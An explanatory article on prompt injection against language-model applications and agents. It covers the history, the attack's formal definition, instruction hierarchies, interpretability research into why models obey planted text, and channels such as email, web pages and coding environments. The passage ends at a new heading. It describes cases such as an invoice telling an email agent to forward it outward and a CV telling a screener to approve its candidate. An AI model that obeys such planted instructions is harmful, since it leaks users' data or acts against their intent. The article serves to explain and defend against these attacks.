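# Prompt injection: how the attacks work and why language models are open to them

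## What is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the software will pass to the model, and the model treats it as an instruction, although the attacker has no authority to give one. The text may be a customer's message to a support chatbot, or a line that a stranger has put in a web page, email or file for an AI assistant to read later. Depending on what the software can do, the result may be a silly reply, a false summary or a leaked private document. OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, has ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications in every edition of its list since 2023, according to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how people write such attacks.

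### Models, context windows and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens, outputs one more, adds it to the end, and repeats. The sequence it reads is called its context window, and the important fact for security is that the model has only one. Apart from what the model learned in training, anything that affects its next output has to be in that sequence, including the developer's rules, the customer's question, and the web page the software has just fetched.

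Vendors train their models further on text laid out as conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, defines the input as a list of messages, each with a role. The role is "system" for OpenAI's own messages, "developer" for the firm that built the application, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's earlier outputs, and "tool" for text that a program returns. The application, not the model, sets these roles. Outside OpenAI, people usually call the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context window the system prompt.

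A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to search the web, run code or send an email. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. For example, a small firm might use an agent as an email assistant, with tools to search the mailbox, open attachments and send messages. A clerk asks it to summarise a supplier's invoice. Near the bottom of the invoice, someone has added a request to send a copy to an outside address printed below it.

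*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's loop into six steps, which run as follows for the clerk's request.

1. The agent receives the developer's system prompt and the clerk's message.
2. It may fetch background material from a document store, such as the firm's notes on its suppliers. Many agents skip this.
3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do next. This is optional too.
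4. The model generates a tool call, that is, the name of a tool and the values to give it. Here it calls the tool that opens attachments and names the invoice.
5. Ordinary software runs the call.
6. The software appends the result, the full text of the invoice, to the context window, and the loop starts again.

On the second pass, the model's input contains the developer's rules, the clerk's request, the model's own tool call and the invoice, including the added sentence. If the model writes a summary and ends its turn, nothing has gone wrong. The summary may well mention the odd sentence, since it is part of the invoice and the clerk would probably like to know about it. But if the model writes a call to the email tool with the outside address as recipient, the software will send the invoice there, and the prompt injection will have succeeded. The software runs this call just as it ran the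 earlier one, because both are well-formed requests from the model. A chatbot without tools that read the same invoice could at worst write something misleading. An agent can take actions that nobody can undo, which is why OpenAI lists sending an email among the tool calls that need extra care.

Conventional programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent keeps everything in one context, with markers between the parts, although the parts deserve very different degrees of trust. They class the system prompt and the user's message as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent does not control the environment they come from. They call document stores and training data partially trusted because most researchers assume this material is clean, while some study attackers who have tampered with it.

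### The formal picture

Researchers usually write the context as C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data (retrieved documents, tool results, web pages, and stored memories). The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as information. In Damianakis and Psounis's version, an attacker writes a text x and places it either in u (direct injection) or in a segment of d (indirect injection). The attack works if the model treats x as a high-authority instruction and produces an output R that breaks the rules in s or goes against what the user meant by u.

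To turn this into something measurable, they fix the attacker's objective O and a judge that looks at R and decides whether it achieves O in violation of the rules. The attacker then wants the text with the best odds:

sup over x of Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = true ], with R drawn from the model's outputs on the altered context.

In the clerk's case, s is the developer's rules, u is the request for a summary, d is the invoice, x is the added sentence, and O is the outside address receiving a copy. The formula includes a probability because a model's output is partly random. The same invoice can have no effect on one run and divert the model on the next, so a single test in which the attack fails proves little. A defender also can't try every x, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible texts of only 50 tokens.

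The definition of prompt injection depends on what the user meant. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line telling the reader to send a completed report to an address below. That line is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content to report if the user has asked for a summary.

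Whether the request in the invoice is an attack also depends on the clerk's instruction, u. Suppose the clerk had written, "Do what the supplier asks for in this invoice." Sending the copy would then be the task, and an assistant that refused would fail at it. The invoice is identical in both cases, so no filter that inspects only the invoice can tell an attack from a legitimate request.

The delegation is what the user has authorised the agent to do, and it has limits even when the wording is broad. Chang and colleagues hold that the user's task and the governing policy still limit any authority the user passes on. If the added sentence had asked for the firm's payroll file, "do what the supplier asks for" would hardly cover it. Other cases are less clear. A clerk who says "deal with this invoice" has probably authorised a payment and perhaps a reply, but it is not obvious whether that includes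 sending a copy to a third address. The sender matters too. In an example from the same paper, an email asks the recipient to get back with details of a stock market flotation, which may be an ordinary request from a colleague or an attack from someone outside.

The split between u and d has a smaller problem. If the clerk pastes the invoice into the chat instead of pointing to the attachment, the outsider's sentence becomes part of u, though the clerk did not write it. OpenAI's format allows for this, since the user role also serves as a catch-all for data the application wants to supply. Sorting attacks by author is cleaner than sorting them by position. Direct injection is then text that the application's user types to subvert it, and indirect injection is text that a third party has planted in content the model reads, even if an unsuspecting user pasted it in.

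### The intended order of authority

Model vendors do tell their models whom to obey. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec has six levels, and the clerk's request fits into them like this:

| Level | What belongs there | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules that nobody can override | Bans on helping with catastrophic harm |
| System | Rules that OpenAI can vary by product or type of user | Settings for the user's age |
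| Developer | Instructions from the firm that built the application | The rules of the email assistant |
| User | Instructions from the person using it | "Summarise the invoice" |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override | The usual style of a summary |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text | The invoice, with the added sentence |

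An instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-level text change how it interprets higher-level principles, whether through orders or moral appeals. The model should ignore any instructions in the bottom row unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. Of the clerk's two requests, "summarise the invoice" and "do what the supplier asks for", only the second delegates authority to the supplier. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that when instructions conflict, the model should favour the spirit as well as the letter of the higher one.

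Other vendors have broadly similar schemes. The researchers Damianakis and Psounis combined several vendors' documents into one ranking, which no standards body has endorsed. Hard safety rules come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Tool results, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents and text quoted inside a user's message come last and have no authority. The vendors disagree about how far a model should trust its own earlier turns. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, also treats tools' descriptions of themselves as untrusted, though a developer might take them for part of the application.

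OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new edition reorganises the guidance around five values, of which faithfulness to human intent comes first (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and called the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", but he found a change in the list of risks. The 2025 edition mentioned malicious instructions on a website as one of several ways a model could end up with the wrong goal, and the new edition makes manipulation by third parties a separate category.

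All of this describes how vendors want models to behave. OpenAI said in the 2025 edition that its production models did not yet fully behave this way. A model learns the ranking in training, and nothing in the context window enforces it.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection targets the instructions of an application or a user, and it works because the model does not keep those instructions separate from other text. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as injection only if there is a system prompt or a user's instruction to override, whatever the attack's wording.

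Their examples show that prompt injection and jailbreaking can occur separately. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, or a translation tool to write computer code, is an injection, but it breaks only the application's rules. The same output would be acceptable from that model in another setting. The "grandma" exploit asks the model to play a grandmother who recites forbidden material. If the model has no system prompt, this is a jailbreak but not an injection.

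Some attacks are both prompt injections and jailbreaks. If a stranger's web page causes someone's assistant to write material that its maker trained it to refuse, the stranger has overridden the user's request and defeated the safety training. Attackers have also reused in injections some techniques that they first developed for jailbreaking, such as giving the model a persona.

The invoice example shows why the distinction matters in practice. Emailing an invoice is a routine task for an office assistant. Safety training would not and should not teach a model to refuse it, so a model immune to every known jailbreak could still send the copy.

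Early papers counted the evasion of content restrictions as a kind of prompt injection, so prompt injection figures from 2022 and 2023 may include such evasion too.

### The reports of 2022 and 2023

The first known report of prompt injection was private. In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI security company Preamble says it wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after finding that it could subvert classification tasks on a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. OpenAI confirmed receipt. Preamble published the exchange on 22 September, and the next day its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment on *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier. This account is Preamble's own, but *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi,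 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events.

By the time Preamble went public, others had found the problem independently. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a taunt instead, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but GPT-3 still output the taunt.

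The next day, the software developer Simon Willison popularized the name in a post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He recognized Goodside's trick as a security hole because developers were building products the same way, by joining their own instructions and a customer's text into one string. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a careless program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so any database code in the input gets run. Willison (2025) credits an earlier use of the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on 13 May 2022 whether something like SQL injection would work on services built on GPT-3.

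Within days, Twitter users publicly demonstrated the attack by getting a recruitment startup's bot to repeat nonsense and disclose its own instructions. The bot, launched on 15 September, used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied both results in a paper that year, calling them goal hijacking and prompt leaking.

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that a third party could also inject instructions. Companies had begun to connect models to search engines, email and code repositories, so an attacker without access to the victim's session could leave text where the victim's model was likely to find it. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection and showed that it worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications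 built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could run in a browser sidebar and read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected it even when the user could not see them. A person who typed an injection into a chatbot mostly caused trouble for the company that ran it, whereas an injection planted in a web page could reach every user whose assistant read the page.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as code. In his first post, Willison hoped for a language model with the same separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered such a model, and that text in the data slot could still take it over. Four days after that post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that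 he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

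## Why do language models confuse data with instructions?

In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with separate slots for instructions and data. Vendors have since given their models roles, markers and a written order of authority, yet models still sometimes obey text that has no authority. This is partly because a model receives a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design stops any part of it from acting as an instruction. Training may add to the problem, because it rewards models for carrying out requests and may teach them to recognise a request by its tone. The problem also comes partly from the work agents do, since an agent that never acted on what it read would be of little use.

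Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* says scientists do not know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way vendors train them. Experiments published between 2024 and 2026 give a partial answer.

### How a database keeps them apart

The comparison with SQL injection shows what language models lack. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by the customer's name. The programmer can rule out SQL injection with a parameterised query, which works in four steps.

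1. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it: find the orders where the customer's name equals (gap).
2. The database parses the command and settles its structure, including which table to read and which column to compare.
3. The program sends the visitor's text separately.
4. The database compares that text with the names in the column. If the text contains database code, the database looks for a customer with that odd name and finds nobody.

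By step 3 the database has already fixed the operation, so nothing the visitor types can change it, not even an attack that nobody has thought of yet. The programmer therefore doesn't need a list of dangerous phrases. Processors have a similar protection. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* that modern processors can mark regions of memory as not executable, and that all major operating systems adopted such protection more than 20 years ago.

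The email assistant that reads the clerk's invoice has no equivalent of step 2. The model has to infer its task from its context window, which includes the invoice.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C warns security engineers against relying on the comparison between the two attacks. He grants that they look alike. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the model obeys a hidden instruction in the CV to approve the candidate, it has treated data as an instruction. But a database handles instructions and data differently, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because inside it, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

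He would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone who lacks its privileges tricks into acting for them, as whoever added the sentence did with the clerk's assistant. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model.

### One sequence of tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector at the current position. The model first gives every token i up to that point a weight:

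α_i = exp(q·k_i / √m) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √m)

Here q is a vector computed from the current position, k_i is a vector computed from token i, and m is the number of entries in each. The weight is large when q and k_i match well, in a sense the model has learned. The model then computes another vector from each token and adds these vectors up, each multiplied by its token's weight. Every layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has learned its own kind of match.

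The formula doesn't include who wrote token i. Every weight is greater than zero, so any token in the context window can in principle affect the next output. Damianakis and Psounis attribute both the power of language models and prompt injection to this single design choice. The weights also add up to one, so any attention to the sentence added to the invoice reduces the attention to other tokens. A developer could force the weights on the invoice to zero, but then the model couldn't summarise it.

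Putting the developer's rules before the invoice doesn't help much. Because the model processes the rules first, the invoice cannot alter the vectors computed for them. But the model predicts the next token from the last position in the sequence, which draws on both the rules and the invoice.

This leaves the role markers between the parts, which the application inserts and an outsider normally cannot. But a marker is just another token with a vector. It affects the output through the same weighted sums as any word in the invoice, and its effect depends on training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers back to a formatting habit. Early models continued whatever text they were given, so a question might produce another question. People got answers by writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Vendors later replaced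 these labels with formal markers and came to rely on them for security as well.

### What the markers achieve

If models learn what a marker means, models with broadly similar architectures may treat the same marker quite differently. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that they do in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as replying in JSON, a data format, and replying in plain prose. In the conflict condition, one instruction was in the system prompt and its opposite was in the user's message. In the control condition, both were in the user's message. Comparing the two conditions shows the effect of putting an instruction in the system prompt.

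All eight models followed instructions more than 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When instructions conflicted, Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often if it was in the system prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often, even though the system prompt has higher authority. Overall, placing an instruction in the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it, made three less likely, and had almost no effect on two. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role in its format, so its system text goes into the user's turn.

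The researchers moved the same instructions between channels, so the result is causal evidence about model behaviour. However, the instructions came from developers and users, who both have some authority, and mostly concerned format and style. The result doesn't show how a model treats instructions in a document from a stranger, such as an invoice.

Zverev and colleagues tested the separation of instructions from data more directly. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for the instruction and one for the data. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x a probe, meaning a short request that has nothing to do with the task. The separation score is

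sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ, and E is the average over many examples. The first term puts the probe in the data, where the model should only process it. The second puts the probe in the instruction, where the model should carry it out. A model that merely joined its two inputs together, and so produced the same output either way, would score zero.

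Nobody can compute this directly, because the set of possible outputs is far too large. The researchers therefore chose probes whose answer is a single word that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score counts only the examples in which the model answers the probe when it is part of the instruction. It is the share of these in which the model does not answer the probe when it is part of the data.

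The test set, called SEP, has 9,160 examples built from 30 kinds of task and 100 handwritten probes, none of them malicious. Nine models from 2024 and earlier scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered nearly four fifths of these probes even when they were in the data. In a separate demonstration, a version of Phi-3 acted as an email client, with a system prompt that forbade it to act on requests in emails. When it read a friendly message that asked for a confirmation, it still called the tool to send one.

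These low scores overstate the problem in one respect. The models had no separate input for data, so the researchers put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, even though vendors train models to do what users ask. When the researchers labelled the two parts and told GPT-4 to take instructions only from the first, its score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers had also used it to write much of the test. Even with the labels, it carried out hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data.

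The scores rose with no change to the architecture or the weights, so although a single token sequence makes the confusion possible, it doesn't determine how often the confusion happens. Further training also raised the scores of the open models, but made them less useful. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture itself in *ASIDE*, giving the same word a different starting vector in data than in instructions.

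### What models learn in training

One cause, according to the Schneier essay, is that vendors reward models for being helpful, which mostly means doing what someone has asked. A cashier who got a strange request for the contents of the till might ask the manager, but a language model will usually just decide, because its makers designed it to give an answer and to please. The essay calls this overconfidence and eagerness to please "training choices", which implies that vendors could choose otherwise.

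If training for helpfulness were the main cause, better models might confuse data with instructions more often, and the SEP results offer some evidence of this. GPT-3.5 scored 56.6% on separating the two, compared with 20.8% for GPT-4. Llama-2 also beat Llama-3, and the smaller Gemma beat the larger. Zverev and colleagues suspect that the weaker models separated better only because they struggled to do two things at once. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, however, the effect of the system prompt grew with size within the Gemma-4 family, from about zero in the smallest model to 19 and then 45 percentage points.

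A more direct test compares a model before and after it learns to follow instructions. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One version had only been through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, while the other had also been trained to follow instructions. Both received the same prompts, in which the system prompt limited the model to customer service for a made-up company and the user tried to override that limit. The pre-trained version complied with 65% of the attacks, and the instruction-trained version with 28%.

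This result counts against the simplest version of the training explanation. The model tended to follow injected instructions before it was ever rewarded for obedience, perhaps because answers so often follow requests in ordinary text, and instruction training weakened that tendency. However, a modern model's later training usually teaches it to refuse some requests as well as to obey, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It also covers only one small model and attacks typed by the user.

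Training may do more damage through what it teaches models about roles. In ordinary conversation data, the style of a text matches its marker. Text after a user marker contains requests, text after a tool marker looks like a web page or program output, and text after a reasoning marker reads like someone thinking through a problem. A model that learned to identify roles by style would therefore predict this data about as well as one that learned to use the markers. Style and marker conflict only when someone puts a user's kind of sentence inside a web page, as an attacker does.

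Ye and colleagues tested which of the two dominates, using a different kind of probe from the ones in SEP. In this field a probe is usually a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal vectors. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool markers in turn, then trained a probe to tell which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical across the five roles, the probe could learn only what the markers did to the vectors.

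The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, processed by the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user markers. In the latter case, the probe assigned the same text a 2% probability of coming from the user.

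A repeat of the test on four models used 200 real conversations, with users' messages wrapped in tool markers as if they had come from a web page. The probes still gave the text a 76–88% probability of being the user's, and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's. The probes had learned only from markers, yet they responded mainly to style when the two conflicted, so the models must represent markers and style in much the same way.

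The researchers changed the markers directly, so their finding that markers have little effect on the internal state is causal. It does not establish whether that internal state then leads a model to comply. There are two kinds of evidence on that question.

Ye and colleagues tested whether wording has a causal effect. They wrote passages that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for granting a harmful request, then placed them in users' messages. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rephrased the passages to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, success fell to 10%. In a related comparison, the quality of the argument hardly mattered, as absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. So style affects behaviour, although rephrasing could have changed other things about the text besides its resemblance to the model's reasoning.

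The probe's rating is only correlated with the attack's success. The researchers hid the same request in web pages, asking the model to leak a file, and framed it in 212 ways, some of which simply declared that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time in the group the probe rated least like a user's message, and 70% of the time in the group the probe rated most like one. The correlation held after the researchers controlled for the role each framing claimed. But a framing might raise both the probe's rating and the success rate separately, for instance by making the request clearer.

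The probes also suggest why long system prompts become less effective. The further a token was from the start of the context, the less the models represented it as system text, and inserting extra system markers made no difference. All four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

### Attention during an attack

If the weights add up to one, a successful injection might work by drawing attention away from the original instruction. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked for this in five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each head, they added up the weights that the last token of the input gave to the original instruction:

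Attn(I) = Σ α_i, over all tokens i in the instruction I

In Llama-3-8B, certain attention heads shifted much of their attention from the original instruction to the injected one when the data contained an attack. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect, and it was larger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often. They found these heads using only 30 random sentences and a crude override, and the heads showed the same shift with other attacks.

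That result did not show whether any additional text would have the same effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared successful and failed attacks on two models from 2026. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same layout. The paper reports AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

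| Internal signal | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention leaving the instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Injected text resembling system text (adapted from Ye and colleagues) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention shifted much more in the attacks that worked, so added text alone does not explain the shift. The role signal showed the same pattern, which gives some independent support to Ye and colleagues. The classifier trained to detect injections did better on the attacks that failed, possibly because text that looks like an attack is easier to detect and to resist.

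All of these are correlations. A model has to attend to an instruction in order to carry it out, so the shift in attention may be part of carrying out the injected instruction rather than the reason the model obeys it. Testing for a cause means changing the attention and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *IterInject* (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking attention to the injected text in a band of later layers reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 of 28 when it was blocked in earlier layers. This is causal evidence, but the sample is small and most of the attacks still succeeded.

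### Models that register the difference and comply anyway

Ye and colleagues describe role confusion as a failure to identify where text comes from. In other experiments, models sometimes followed the wrong instruction even though their internal state contained the right distinction.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave models the same command in two settings. In one, the user asked the model to execute the command, and in the other, to summarise a note containing it. The command was sometimes in quotation marks. A probe identified the setting from the model's internal state with an AUROC of about 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This held even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and setting between training and testing, so that a probe relying on the punctuation would fail. A classifier given only surface features such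 as length and position did no better than chance.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Ye and colleagues tested cases where the marker conflicted with the style of the text. Yu and colleagues had the user state in plain words what to do with the command, and both versions of the prompt were ordinary user messages. Models appear to recognize an explicit statement of purpose more reliably than a marker, which is also consistent with GPT-4's improvement on SEP when its prompt stated the rule.

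Yu and colleagues used activation patching to test whether this internal signal affects behaviour. In this method, the researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies part of the internal state from one run into the other. If the output changes, that part of the state has a causal effect. In their test, one prompt asked for the weather and the other for a sum, and the model had to name the right tool. They copied only the component along the direction separating instructions from data. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this switched the choice of tool in 82–98% of cases. In layers 8 to 16 it never did, although a probe could already read the role there.

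Both prompts were genuine user requests, so the role was the same in each. If moving along the "role" direction changes which tool the model picks, that direction must encode more than role. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with attacks planted in the tool results, editing the model's state along this direction left the attacks' success rate near its starting value of 34.6%. Editing along a different direction, taken from the contrast between hijacked and resisted runs, lowered it to 21.2%. So at least in these tests, the cleanest measure of role did not determine whether a realistic attack worked.

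Wen and colleagues found a similar gap between registering an attack and resisting it. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect the attack from the first of 36 layers. They then took runs in which the model complied and replaced its internal state with the average state from runs in which it resisted. Doing this in the first 18 layers had little effect. At layer 24 it turned compliance into refusal in about 92% of cases, while random changes of the same size had a much smaller effect. Most of the relevant signal was already in the vectors that reached layer 24, so the decision does not seem to arise there.

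It is uncertain how far this extends. The figure fell to about 12% with more varied attacks from public collections, and to 21% when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In tests with agents, replacing the state at any single point did no better than a random change, perhaps because the decision spreads over several steps.

A signal that predicts whose instructions a model will follow can't necessarily be used to change its behavior. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B whether it would follow the system or the user with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the features of the prompt alone. They then tried to make it follow the system by adding a vector to its internal state. The vector that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while an average of four vectors that did little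 individually raised it to 53.0%. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that adding vectors made a model follow instructions more closely whether they came from the system or the user, and that even random vectors had this effect.

Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues that examined 634 turns in which a probe had detected an injection in Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk in what it wrote but took no defensive action. Better markers would not obviously help in such cases, because the model had already identified the problem.

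### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Even if a model could always tell who wrote what, and never obeyed a stranger, the text it was given to work on would still have to affect what it did. When a clerk asks an AI assistant to "deal with this invoice", the assistant has to find the amount, the due date and the account number, check whether the order has arrived, and pay, query or forward the invoice depending on what it finds.

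The comparison with databases fails here for a reason unrelated to tokens. In a parameterised query, the programmer chooses the operation in advance, and the visitor's text affects which orders come back. The clerk hasn't chosen the operation, and is using an agent partly to avoid having to. The assistant is supposed to decide which tools to call, and in what order, based on what it reads.

Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, in which the user has authorised the agent to decide what to do based on what it finds. Their examples include following a configuration file and carrying out a conditional request. They found that most benchmarks contain only tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. An agent can do well on those by ignoring anything in its data that might influence its plan, so the benchmarks overstate how well defences of this kind work. When they built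 a benchmark with context-dependent tasks, many of these defences did not generalise to it.

SEP has the same limit. Zverev and colleagues require a model to treat data as passive and never carry out an instruction found in it. That rule suits a task like judging the sentiment of a paragraph, and because their probes are unrelated to the task, the correct response is always clear. But the rule would be wrong when a user has delegated authority to a document, for instance by asking an agent to install a program by following its manual.

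No experiment has measured how much of the problem comes from tasks of this kind rather than from architecture or training. People whose job is to act on what strangers tell them have the same problem, though they usually handle it better than language models do. The Schneier essay describes an exception, in which a man telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

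## How does injected text reach a model?

An attacker can type into the chat box (direct injection) or put text in anything an agent will read later (indirect injection). *LivePI* (2026), a test of personal assistants, lists emails, group chats, local files, web pages, responses from other software, code repositories and executable files as possible channels for an outsider's text. The danger depends on who can write to a channel and what the agent can do after reading it. The table gives typical cases, and many products combine several of them.

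| Deployment | What it reads | Who can write there | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Messages, pasted text, uploaded files | The user, and whoever wrote the pasted text or the file | Reply |
| Retrieval system | Passages from a document store | Anyone whose documents enter the store | Answer, rank or score |
| Email and office assistant | Mail, calendar entries, shared documents | Anyone who has the user's address or can share a file | Search private files, send messages |
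| Browser or computer-use agent | Web pages, screenshots | Site owners, advertisers, people who post comments | Click, fill in forms, buy things, often while logged in as the user |
| Coding agent | Code, documentation, packages, bug reports, program output | Contributors, package authors, often anyone who can file a bug report | Run commands, change code, install software |
| Team of agents | Other agents' messages, shared notes | Anyone whose text has reached one of the agents | Whatever any agent in the team can do |

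### Channels by type of deployment

In a plain chatbot, nearly everything in the context window comes from the developer or the user. A retrieval system adds passages from a document store. The operator may consider the store internal, even if it contains customers' support tickets and pages copied from the web. Wang and colleagues call tampering with such a store supply-chain injection.

Some applications read people's work to judge it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, seven described attacks on AI reviewers or graders. These attacks can do harm even if the model has no tools, as long as someone relies on the score. The same is true of a CV that tells a recruiter's system to approve the candidate.

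A stranger needs only an address to send someone an email, and calendar invitations work in much the same way. An office assistant has to read this material, and to be useful it also needs access to private files and a way to send messages. Some organisations configure their systems to trust internal mail. That helps against strangers, but Chang and colleagues point out that a malicious employee could then send the same injection an outsider would and face fewer restrictions.

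*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) divides web agents into chatbots that search the web, agents that operate a browser, and custom programs with a narrow job, such as extracting product data from shop listings. All of them read text written by strangers. An injection can bias a search chatbot's answer, while a browser agent might follow a link, submit a form or reveal something from another part of the session. A page can also have many authors, and a user who trusts a shop may not have thought about the people who write its reviews.

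Coding agents probably read the widest variety of material. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested command-line agents by planting text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, and tracked what the agents read across 12 types of surface. Some of this text was in place before the agent started, but some appeared only when the agent ran something, for instance in an error message, so a scan of the files beforehand could miss it. The agent can't avoid these places, because fixing a bug usually means reading the error message.

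These agents' only tool ran one shell command per turn. With it, they could read and edit files, install packages and contact servers. An email tool can leak whatever the assistant can read, but a shell can do nearly anything the user's account permits, including changing software the user will run later.

In a team of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that such systems often assume an agent's output is valid. Suppose one agent summarises invoices and another makes the payments. A supplier cannot write to the payment agent directly but can influence the summary, which the payment agent receives from the firm's own system. Vendors' rules give messages from other agents no authority, but they do not tell the payment agent which parts of a summary came from the supplier.

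### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

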